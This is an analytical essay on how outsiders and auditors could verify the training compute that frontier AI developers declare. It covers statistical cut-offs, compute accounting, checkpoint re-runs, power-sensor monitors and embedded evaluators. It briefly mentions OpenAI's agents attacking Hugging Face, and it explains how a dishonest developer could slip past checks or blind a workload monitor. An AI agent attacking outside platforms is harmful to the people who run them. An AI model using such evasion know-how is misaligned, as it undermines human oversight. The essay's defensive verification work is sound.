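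That price is low, but possible for a customer signing contracts of this size, so the memo's figure for 2025 is compatible with the accounts. If the figure is right, $2 an hour is too high a price for the first half of 2026, and the spending on training, research and internal use bought between 5.4×10^27 and 9.5×10^27 FLOP, rather than 4.3×10^27. If the true capacity was lower, the implied price would be closer to $2. The two sources together don't determine either the price or the capacity, because calculating one requires knowing the other.

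OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts is harder to check. Dividing it by the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025 gives 1.1 kilowatts each, which is reasonable for a mixture of old and new chips. But Epoch AI based its estimate on electricity figures from OpenAI, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the 1.9 gigawatts is correct.

The forecast of seven to eight gigawatts deserves much less trust than the figure for 2025, because OpenAI was predicting a competitor's plans, which then changed. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, and it signed roughly $245 billion more after that. OpenAI wrote the memo before many of these deals, just after Anthropic presented its first Mythos model in the spring.

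### Grading each number

The memo shows why an estimator should grade each number separately, since one document can contain both what a company knows about itself and its guesses about others. It helps to ask who measured the number, who has checked it, and how many people have passed it on.

Audited accounts are the best-checked evidence of a developer's compute. For Anthropic, only the annual figures are audited, so the best-checked figures are for 2025, when it spent $7.3 billion on computing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Auditors check whether a company owed and paid the money, but they have no reason to check how many operations the money bought.

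The figures for 2026, including the $8.945 billion and the $2.38 billion, are unaudited. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that its contents may still change. The figures still deserve a high grade, because a company that misstates its finances in a registration statement takes a legal risk that it doesn't take in a blog post.

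A supplier's filing can be as good evidence of a developer's compute as the developer's own. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that a competitor's registration statement disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract before Anthropic published anything. When buyer and seller both report a deal, an outsider can compare the two accounts, so neither company can easily exaggerate alone.

Ordinary company statements rank lower. They are often true, but nobody outside the company has checked them, and the company chooses what to measure. In its reply to the OpenAI memo, Anthropic called a new deal its "most significant compute commitment to date", which is almost no help in estimating its compute. A statement about capacity already in use is stronger evidence than one about capacity planned for 2030.

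Leaks are harder to rank because they vary widely. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are audited, but the public has them only through the journalist Ed Zitron, with verification by the *Financial Times*. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors treats them as "reported, not filed", which seems right. They deserve more confidence than the memo's 1.9 gigawatts, which nobody is known to have audited. The memo's figures for Anthropic deserve even less.

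Reports whose sources the reader can't identify or examine rank lowest. They can be quite accurate. Before the first amendment, Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) relayed press reports of $16.8 billion in revenue for Anthropic's third quarter, and the filed figure was $16.956 billion. Bloomberg's figure for the adjusted operating margin, which thezvi repeats, was less close. It was 11%, while the amendment gave 15%, although the two may have excluded different costs. Repetition can make such a report look stronger than it is. In November the *Financial Times* reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which would be useful evidence about power. Reuters repeated the story but said it couldn't verify it independently, so there was still only one source.

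Analysts' estimates don't fit on this scale because they depend on their inputs. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips will peak in 2027 and that custom chips from Broadcom will make up over 70% by the end of the decade. An estimator could use those shares to choose a figure for power or price per chip, but the shares come from a model, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the composition of its fleet.

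A calculated figure is no more reliable than its weakest important input. The 4.3×10^27 FLOP figure for Anthropic combines a filed total with a news outlet's subtraction, an assumed price and an assumed utilisation, so it would be wrong to describe it as "from the filing". The equivalent figure for OpenAI is even weaker. According to capefearadvisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. If all of that had paid for chips at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, it would have bought about 1.2×10^28 FLOP. That total would cover every use, including ChatGPT, and the leaked accounts do not show how much of it went on training.

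## Comparing the three figures and judging a gap

By the end of January 2027, Developer A has declared 5.1×10^27 FLOP for its project and the panel has forecast 5.6×10^27. Suppose an outsider has also estimated 5.2×10^27 from suppliers' delivery figures. The three figures are within 10% of one another, so nobody has a reason to ask questions. But their agreement means little unless a false declaration would have stood out. Imagine instead that Developer A still plans to use 5.1×10^27 but declares 3×10^27, or 2×10^27.

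A verifier, meaning anyone who compares the figures, should first make sure that all three cover the same work and dates, then express the gap as a ratio. If the gap exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, the verifier asks the developer to explain it and revises the estimate based on the answer. An auditor gets involved only if a large gap remains.

### Matching the rules and the dates

The calculations below assume that the panel had already allowed for synthetic data, which Epoch AI's figures generally leave out. If the panel had not, its forecast would rise in proportion, from 5.6×10^27 to about 6.8×10^27. An estimate based on chips or electricity is too high instead, because it includes whatever else ran on the machines. If Developer A trained its abandoned versions on the same chips during the project, the total the outsider is estimating would include them and come to 5.7×10^27.

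Dates matter just as much. Compute that grows fivefold a year grows by half in three months, so a verifier whose dates are off by one quarter will find a 50% gap where none exists. Denain and Wu faced this problem when they compared the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, with the models each had released. Companies pay for a model's compute months before the model comes out, so Denain and Wu matched spending with releases one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 models.

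The gap should be a ratio because errors in compute multiply. Suppose the true figure is 5.1×10^27 FLOP. Declarations of 2.55×10^27 and 10.2×10^27 are then both wrong by a factor of two, which makes them equally far from the truth on a logarithmic scale, even though the first is too low by 2.55×10^27 and the second too high by 5.1×10^27.

### A cut-off for Developer A

The verifier next needs to know how wrong the forecast and the estimate could be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the forecast is within a factor of four of the truth, and the same chance that the outside estimate is within a factor of three. The factor of four is wider than the panel's own range, which made little allowance for a surprise like GPT-5. The factor of three is the 90% interval that Epoch AI's guide to its database, *Estimation*, gives for estimates labelled "Confident". An estimate can get that label if the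 estimator had to guess only the utilisation. Both widths are illustrative, and anyone can repeat the calculation with others.

If the two errors are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the verifier can average the logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise figure. The weight is one divided by the square of the interval's half-width. The half-widths are log10(4) = 0.602 and log10(3) = 0.477, so the weights are 2.76 and 4.39, and the centre is

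(2.76 × log10(5.6) + 4.39 × log10(5.2)) / (2.76 + 4.39) ≈ 0.728,

which corresponds to 5.35×10^27 FLOP. The new half-width is 1/√(2.76 + 4.39) ≈ 0.374, or a factor of about 2.4. The 90% interval therefore runs from 2.3 to 12.7×10^27.

A declaration of 2×10^27 falls below the interval, so the verifier flags it. The flag means only that Developer A has to answer some questions. A declaration of 3×10^27 passes, although it is about 40% below the true figure. Correcting the forecast for synthetic data would raise the cut-off only from 2.3×10^27 to 2.4×10^27, which would change neither result.

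The forecast and the estimate are worth comparing before they are averaged. With these widths, they should differ by less than a factor of six about 90% of the time. If they differ by more, one of them probably contains a mistake, and the average would hide it.

More sources narrow the interval, but slowly. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, makes the same calculation for measuring underground nuclear explosions from the shock waves they send through the Earth. If one method is accurate to within a factor of 2, two independent methods combined are accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within 1.5. Once Developer A's model is released, the verifier could add a third source by estimating the model's compute from its test scores. Epoch AI sometimes does this by comparing a model's scores with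 those of models whose compute it knows. If such an estimate were accurate to within a factor of 10, it would narrow the combined factor only from 2.4 to 2.2. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the developer says about its chips.

### When both figures come from the company

The combined interval is too narrow if the forecast and the estimate tend to be wrong in the same direction, as they will if both start from the same company announcement. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the weights stay the same, the factor grows from 2.4 to 2.9. The cut-off then falls to 1.9×10^27, and the false declaration of 2×10^27 passes.

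A dishonest company could exploit this. Suppose Developer A declares 2×10^27 and also claims the project will last 40 days. The outsider has counted the chips correctly but takes the duration from the declaration, so the estimate drops from 5.2×10^27 to 2.1×10^27. Combining this estimate with the forecast gives a centre of about 3.1×10^27 and a cut-off of 1.3×10^27, so the declared figure passes easily.

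Adding more estimates of the same kind would not help because, as the Office of Technology Assessment explains, combining methods reduces random error but not systematic error. The verifier should therefore list where each input came from. For example, Epoch AI's chip count for OpenAI would be a poor check on an OpenAI declaration that was based on the same electricity figures. In Developer A's case, the outsider could assume a typical duration or look for electricity data showing when the site was busy.

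### False alarms

A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so a truthful declaration has a 5% chance of looking too low. If six developers each truthfully declare four projects a year, the verifier should expect 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms. The chance of at least one in a given year is 71%, and the chance of two or more is 34%. The number of declarations is realistic, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 23 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027. Epoch AI's implies about 50, which would mean 2.5 false alarms.

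If the verifier accepted only a 1% chance of flagging a truthful declaration, it would raise about one false alarm every four years. But the cut-off for Developer A would fall to 1.6×10^27, and the declaration of 2×10^27 would pass.

False alarms may also occur together. In their simulations, Denain and Wu treat chip prices and utilisation as largely common to the whole market, and draw one value of each for all the models. If a verifier assumes too high a utilisation for everyone, many truthful declarations will look too low in the same year. Many flags in the same direction are therefore a reason to check the verifier's assumptions before suspecting the developers.

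Something similar happened with nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration later reported "likely" Soviet violations. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above the limit, depending on the method used to estimate yield. The same methods put roughly as many American tests above it. Measurement error alone could explain the estimates above the limit, and statistical studies concluded that the Soviet Union was observing it.

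American estimates of Soviet explosions also had a systematic error. American scientists had worked out the relation between shock waves and explosive power largely in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the Soviet site transmits it well, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blames the failure to correct for such differences for "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". In 1988 scientists measured a Soviet explosion on site. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom) gives an estimate of 113 kilotons from the shock waves, very close to the on-site result.

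Estimates of compute need the same kind of calibration, against projects whose true compute is known. Open models are the easiest to use because their compute figures are more often available. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined 62 AI systems and found a compute figure for all 35 whose parameters anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. However, closed developers may use different chips and run them more efficiently, so a method that works on open models could still be biased for Developer A. One audited project at a closed developer would probably be more useful for calibration than a dozen open models.

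### Asking, then revising

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend a similar order for dealing with ambiguous evidence. The verifier first asks for clarification, then conducts a focused investigation of the suspicious activity, and only then asks for more intrusive access. In an emergency, they would let the verifier demand that the other side switch off its computers, which would be out of place for a non-binding declaration.

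The request should specify the inputs behind each calculation, such as the number of chips, the duration and the utilisation, as Erben and colleagues suggest. They treat a more than tenfold difference between a developer's hardware and model-design figures as evidence that it is breaking the reporting rules. This threshold is very lenient, but they note that the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest. They also concede that comparing figures cannot expose fraud if the developer supplies all of them.

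Suppose Developer A declares 2×10^27 truthfully and explains that 900,000 of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents will be serving customers. The remaining 600,000 would perform about 2.1×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If customer contracts or network data support the explanation, the verifier should replace the old estimate with 2.1×10^27, and the declaration passes. The arithmetic is the same as for the false 40-day claim, but here somebody other than Developer A can confirm the explanation.

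After the project, a gap can also open between the budget and the reported use. Four innocent causes are likely, and each should leave traces:

| Cause | Effect on the figures | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Use falls short by the planned end date, and the rest appears later | Suppliers' delivery dates; site power that rises late; a new end date published at the time |
| Failed run | The chips do more work than planned; the report exceeds the budget if abandoned work counts | Dated copies of the abandoned model; fault records; bills for the extra chip-hours |
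| Efficiency gain | The project needs fewer operations than planned | Small-scale tests from before the change; a finished model that performs as well as the original budget would suggest |
| Changed plan | Compute moves to another project or another kind of work | A dated revision; a matching rise elsewhere in the company's compute allocation |

GPT-5 would have fitted the last row, according to Epoch AI's explanation. Evidence that dates from before anyone asked about the gap is the most convincing, because a dishonest developer could give any of these explanations afterwards.

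The developer's explanation must also account for the size of the gap. Broken chips are common in large clusters, but they would probably not explain a 30% shortfall. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

### Checks that need no outside estimate

Some false declarations conflict with the developer's other figures. At full speed, Developer A's 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 12.8×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Reported use of 5.1×10^27 therefore implies 40% utilisation, whereas 2×10^27 implies 16%. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Even if Developer A had also declared a budget of 2×10^27, matching its report, it would still have to explain the 16%.

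Another check is to add up spending on each use of compute and compare the sum with the total. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI took a figure of $4.1 billion for training from *The Information* and inferred $2.7 billion for serving customers from the reported revenue and profit margin. The sum is $6.8 billion, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported a total of $7.3 billion. The 7% difference is small, and free use of Claude might explain it. But at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $0.5 billion would buy about 3.6×10^26 FLOP, more than the earlier estimate for all of Anthropic's final training runs in the first half of that year.

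The same difficulty arises with chips. Developer A's machines provide 13.1 billion chip-hours a year, and a 10% error in that total equals 1.9×10^27 FLOP, over a third of the declared project. The check is useful for finding a second project as large as the first, but not for finding a modest overrun. It also fails if the developer conceals a whole data centre, because the totals still balance when both the capacity and its use are missing.

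Verifiers can also compare one year's report with the next. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Suppose Developer A's spending quadruples between 2027 and 2028 while its reported training compute rises only from 5.1×10^27 to 6×10^27 FLOP. If prices and utilisation have not changed, the share of compute going to declared training has fallen to less than a third of what it was. A large increase in customers could explain this, but revenue should then have risen too. The company could also have changed its counting rule, so the verifier should ask for both years' figures under the same rule.

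### How large a misstatement the comparison can find

The cut-off of 2.3×10^27 depends partly on luck. With other errors, the forecast and the estimate might have combined to give 4×10^27, and a declaration of 2×10^27 would have passed. Averaged over all the errors that could have occurred, the chance of a flag is as follows, if the true budget is 5.1×10^27:

| Declared (10^27 FLOP) | Too low by a factor of | Chance of a flag |
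|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | – | 5% |
| 3.0 | 1.7 | 26% |
| 2.0 | 2.6 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 76% |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 90% |

A verifier who wants a 90% chance of noticing an understatement can therefore detect only those of more than about 4.6-fold. The next table repeats the calculation with the forecast still accurate to within a factor of four. The factor of 1.6 is the earlier figure for an estimate from site power, treated here as a 90% interval. It applies only if the whole site works on one project. The factors of 10 and 31 are Epoch AI's intervals for estimates it labels "Likely" and "Speculative". Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative".

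| Outside estimate accurate to within a factor of | Cut-off (10^27 FLOP) | Understatement found 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.2-fold |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.6-fold |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3-fold |
| 31 | 1.5 | 9.9-fold |
| No estimate | 1.4 | 11.8-fold |

For most closed models today, the last two rows are probably the realistic ones.

These chances also assume that the developer cannot see the forecast and the estimate before it declares. If both figures are public, Developer A can work out the cut-off and safely declare 2.4×10^27. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment argued that a country could not exploit random error in measurements of its tests, because it could not predict which way the error would fall. The outsider could prevent Developer A from working out the cut-off by publishing a cryptographic hash of the estimate before the declaration and revealing the number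 only afterwards.

Repeated understatement is easier to notice. A developer that declares half its true figure has a 37% chance of being flagged each time. Over four projects with independent errors, it has an 85% chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 19% for a truthful developer. The difference would be smaller if the outsider made the same mistake about that developer every time.

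The comparison would rarely catch smaller omissions. If Developer A left out its synthetic data and declared 4.2×10^27 while claiming to include everything, the chance of a flag would rise only from 5% to about 10%. Someone would have to look at the company's own records to find an omission of that size.

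## Having auditors check the developer's records

Suppose Developer A finishes its project in May 2027 and reports 4.2×10^27 FLOP, leaving out the synthetic data that its own counting rule includes. Outsiders would very probably accept the figure. An auditor with access to the company's records could more easily spot the omission. The chips ran for a total of 3.6 billion hours over the 100 days, but at 40% utilisation 4.2×10^27 FLOP takes only about 2.95 billion. The auditor would want to know what the chips did in the other 0.65 billion hours, which is 18 days' work for the whole cluster.

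To ask this, the auditor needs a complete record of the hours and an honest description of the work that filled them. If the developer writes both, it can make them agree. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, conceded that comparisons between a developer's own figures have this weakness. An audit therefore also needs evidence the developer did not produce or could not easily alter.

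### Declared work and undeclared work

An auditor has to establish both that the developer describes its declared work accurately and that it has no other large use of compute. Baker and colleagues divide verification the same way, then split each half in two. For declared work, a verifier checks that the developer produced its models as it claims, and that the models, data and code have any properties the rules require. For undeclared work, the verifier accounts for all the computing at known data centres, then looks for undisclosed ones. Checking a compute declaration involves only three of these four tasks, because the declaration doesn't require a model to have any particular properties.

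Lifland makes the same division and notes that a company can defeat an audit by cheating on either half. If Developer A ran a second project at a third site, even perfect records of the first project wouldn't reveal it. An auditor could also find every chip the company controls and still accept a log in which the company had labeled synthetic data generation as work for customers.

Baker and colleagues address a harder problem than Developer A's. They want methods that would work against a government determined to hide what it is doing, and they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The United Nations is fairly optimistic about the more basic task, and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check today or in the near future.

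### Logging and sorting the work

The most detailed plan for the records themselves is "verified compute allocation disclosures", which the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in November 2026. A company would regularly publish how it had divided its compute among different uses, and an outside auditor would check the reported breakdown. Lifland argued for these disclosures. Larsen and Dean set out a procedure for them and also proposed a cap on research compute, but a company could publish the disclosures without adopting the cap.

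The company would first log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, it would also record the owner, the code, the datasets and any further jobs that the job started. If an AI agent launched the job, the company would record which one. For a customer's request, it would also record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange was later used for training. It would keep the text of the exchange too, unless it had promised the customer not to.

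One illustrative entry covers a research job of 96,000 chip-hours. If all of Developer A's jobs were that size, its 900,000 chips would produce about 22,500 entries in 100 days. No auditor could study each one, but a program could add up the chip-hours and a person could read a sample of the entries.

The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit. Developer A's 500,000 H100s and 400,000 newer chips ran for a total of 2.16 billion chip-hours, which become 3.6 billion H100-equivalent hours if a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s. With a ratio of 2.0, the total would be 3.1 billion. Larsen and Dean would have companies publish their conversion ratios, so readers could at least see when a ratio changed.

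Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose, mainly to separate "capabilities" work, which makes AI systems more capable, from everything else. Work that improves both capability and safety counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the category precisely and that there are many edge cases. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute, serving customers 19%, classifiers that detect misuse 4%, other research 4% and idle chips 7%. A separate 2% goes to customer traffic that feeds into training.

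These categories don't match a declared budget. Developer A's whole plan of 7.5×10^27 FLOP, including small experiments and versions it will abandon, would probably count as capabilities work, so a published percentage would not confirm the 5.1×10^27 FLOP even if the auditor found the percentage exactly right. Larsen and Dean list the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning under internal use of models, so an auditor checking the 1.2×10^27 FLOP for reinforcement learning would have to add entries from two parts of the log. The log contains what the auditor needs, but the company should also label each job with its declared project and budget line.

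Finally, the company estimates how much of its computing power was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet in service. This estimate matters because 7% of Developer A's capacity is about 0.9 billion chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, that would yield 1.3×10^27 FLOP, more than the company plans to use for synthetic data. An auditor should therefore ask for repair records and installation dates.

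### Publishing the result

Larsen and Dean suggest a disclosure every two weeks. At full use, Developer A's cluster performs about 0.7×10^27 FLOP in that time, so the project would span seven reports. Each would include the allocation, the method behind it, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. The company would also randomly select perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, weighted by the compute they used, and describe them.

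The sample is a cheap way of finding large errors. If a fraction f of the compute in that category belongs elsewhere, the chance that at least one of the 30 draws lands on it is

1 − (1 − f)^30.

If 30 GPU-hours are drawn at random from the developer's records, the chance that at least one is in the wrong category is 96% if a tenth of the compute is miscategorised, but only 45% if a fiftieth is. Somebody also has to recognise the mistake from the project's description. The auditor should make the random draw, not the company.

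For Developer A, publishing totals every fortnight would reveal nearly as much about the project's progress as publishing them daily. The company could instead give the auditor a fortnightly log and publish a single audited total at the end of the project. This would preserve most of what Lifland wants, because he thinks publication is desirable but less essential than verified records.

### How accurate an audit could be

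Larsen and Dean do not think their basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to mislead the auditor. No company seems to have tried the scheme, so the 6% is an untested estimate. Larsen and Dean say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. Lifland rates his confidence in his arguments as medium.

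Even so, an error of 6% would be a great improvement on outside evidence. With an outside estimate accurate to within a factor of three, Developer A could understate its budget more than fourfold and still have a 10% chance of escaping notice. An error of 6% in the compute used by all the company's chips over a year is 1.1×10^27 FLOP, enough to hide all the compute used to generate synthetic data. Over the project's 100 days, it is only 0.3×10^27 FLOP. An auditor should therefore check the project over its own dates, and check the annual total separately for undeclared work.

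The true error could be larger for three reasons. The company might leave a site out of its inventory, so that even a complete log of the remaining sites would be wrong. It might put work in the wrong category, or it might rely on outside compute, meaning another company's chips or models. Larsen and Dean worry most about misclassification and outside compute because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. Staff who want a low figure may resolve every doubtful case in the way that lowers it. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not misclassifying work or using outside compute. They also think that a chief executive who had to put the figures in a formal disclosure would first order a lot of internal checking.

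### Bills and chip-hour accounting

The easiest independent evidence comes from companies that have already billed Developer A. Developer A rents one of its two sites, and the cloud company's invoices should show how many chips it supplied and for how long. For the site Developer A owns, the chip supplier knows how many chips it delivered, and the electricity company knows how much power the site used.

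With those totals, the auditor can check that the declared jobs add up to everything the chips could have done, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Developer A's chips provide 13.1 billion H100-equivalent hours a year. The project uses 3.6 billion, so the company has to explain the other 9.5 billion, whether they went to customers, experiments or repairs.

Even if the hours add up, a developer can conceal extra work by understating its utilisation. If the project could have run at 50% utilisation instead of 40%, it would have needed only about 2.9 billion hours, leaving 0.7 billion, enough for another 1.3×10^27 FLOP. To rule this out, an auditor needs to know how efficiently a given job can run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. In the meantime, an auditor could compare the declared utilisation with that of the developer's earlier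 projects.

The auditor could look for sites the company has not mentioned by comparing chip suppliers' sales with the company's inventory, and by using the satellite images and permits that outsiders already study.

### Running part of the training again

An auditor can test a developer's description of a training run by repeating small parts of the run. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one, runs the recorded code on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. The match doesn't have to be exact, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results from rounding.

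Repeating even 1% of Developer A's pre-training would take 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the European threshold, and would occupy a secure cluster of 10,000 H100s for 88 days. The segments that auditors repeat therefore have to be very short. If the company saved enough information to divide pre-training into 100,000 segments, the same cluster could repeat ten of them in less than a day. The chance of finding a problem depends on the share of segments that are false, not on their length. If a fifth are false, ten randomly chosen segments will include at least one false segment 89% of the time.

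This method is best at exposing work that never happened or that differs from its description. It cannot find a second project on other chips, and it is not ready for use against a developer determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to pass a partial re-run, and that someone would have to build clusters that both the developer and the verifier trust.

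### Sensors, signed logs and proofs

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One is security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one with taps on the network between chips and the other with sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. The layers are a plan based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and much of the equipment does not exist yet.

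A chip's electricity use can show what kind of work it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a chip while it was idle, training a model or generating text. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that goes around a cable and measures the current without interrupting it. He then fitted a statistical model to the recordings of idling and text generation only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including those he had disguised in one of five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared text generation, usually within a few seconds.

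The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for each of Developer A's 900,000 chips, an auditor would receive about 100,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, and an auditor could combine readings from many chips, but the method needs testing at a larger scale. It also relies on honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on almost constantly, which made the fault obvious. But when the reference period itself contained training, the monitor could miss later training with no sign that anything was wrong.

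Kimpson designed the method to find forbidden training, but Developer A is allowed to train as much as it likes. In checking a declaration, sensors would mainly show whether the chips the company says were serving customers actually were.

Chips could also produce records. A chip with a built-in secret key can sign a log of the software it has run, and an auditor can confirm that the log came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. Some of the necessary security features are already common. Baker and colleagues expect this method to eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But they warn that the technical problems are unsolved, that the verifier may not trust the chip's supplier, and that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

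A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. In November, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) described a system that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Generating the proof takes about 72 times as much computing as generating the reply, so proving one in a thousand replies, chosen at random, would add about 7% to the computing used for serving. The proofs could support a company's claim that some of its chips were answering customers, but they don't cover training or show how many chip-hours the company used.

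In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a non-specialist's survey of this research, David (in Somerville) concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Baker and colleagues likewise expect people to get around the devices and chip features until there has been substantial progress.

### What employees can tell an auditor

Baker and colleagues consider the layers that rely on staff the closest to ready of the six, because they need no new technology. Large projects involve many people. At Developer A, some decide which jobs get chips, others repair the machines and others pay the cloud company. An auditor who interviewed them separately might learn of a site missing from the inventory, or hear that a team described as working on safety had spent most of the spring on synthetic data.

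How well interviews work depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are. A small group that can lie convincingly may fool the auditor, and a mistaken employee can start a false alarm. Interviews are therefore most useful for helping the auditor decide which records to examine. They work badly if the company chooses whom the auditor may meet, which became one of the main complaints about outside evaluators in 2026.

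### The dispute over embedded evaluators

No outside firm seems to audit training compute at a frontier company yet. The closest precedent is the work of "embedded" evaluators, who assess the safety of a company's models from inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". The White House accord that the large AI companies signed later that month also includes an external auditor. *Trump's AI Accord*, in The National Law Review, reports that the accord is voluntary, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for their tests. The companies and the evaluators had to settle the terms themselves.

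On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data, unfinished models and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. The individual agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected documents. Transluce may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research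 for technical, security or commercial reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo's team may talk to.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, given Transluce's own description.

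Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing, the devices and the workspace. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI also gave METR about $400,000 of free credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A compute auditor could avoid that kind of dependence by doing the calculations on its own machines, since adding up a log takes very little computing.

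Control over publication has caused more trouble. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

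The terms on what outside evaluators may disclose have improved somewhat since the summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial in July and August by METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the November agreements, Transluce may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work.

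Transluce's terms also bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would be unworkable for a compute audit. Developer A's model would be internal throughout the project and perhaps for months afterwards, so an auditor under the same rule could not publicly confirm the reported total until the company chose to release the model.

A compute auditor needs to see job logs, invoices and inventories, but it can publish just a total, a margin of error and a list of what it could not check, none of which reveals how the model works. The audit agreement should guarantee the auditor's right to publish all three, including a statement that the developer refused access to a site or a group of employees. Otherwise readers cannot tell a successful audit from one that the developer obstructed.

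### Certifying the verifiers

In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill that would give such auditors official status. Stan reports that it requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, seven months after Developer A's project ends. The bill concerns organisations that test frontier models, so certification would not necessarily show that an organisation could audit a cluster.

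Certifying auditors does not remove the problem of companies choosing their own. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares proposals for government-licensed verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified those agencies too, but banks paid them for ratings and could switch to a competitor that gave higher ones. Penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, so Scholl thinks the agencies had little reason to behave differently.

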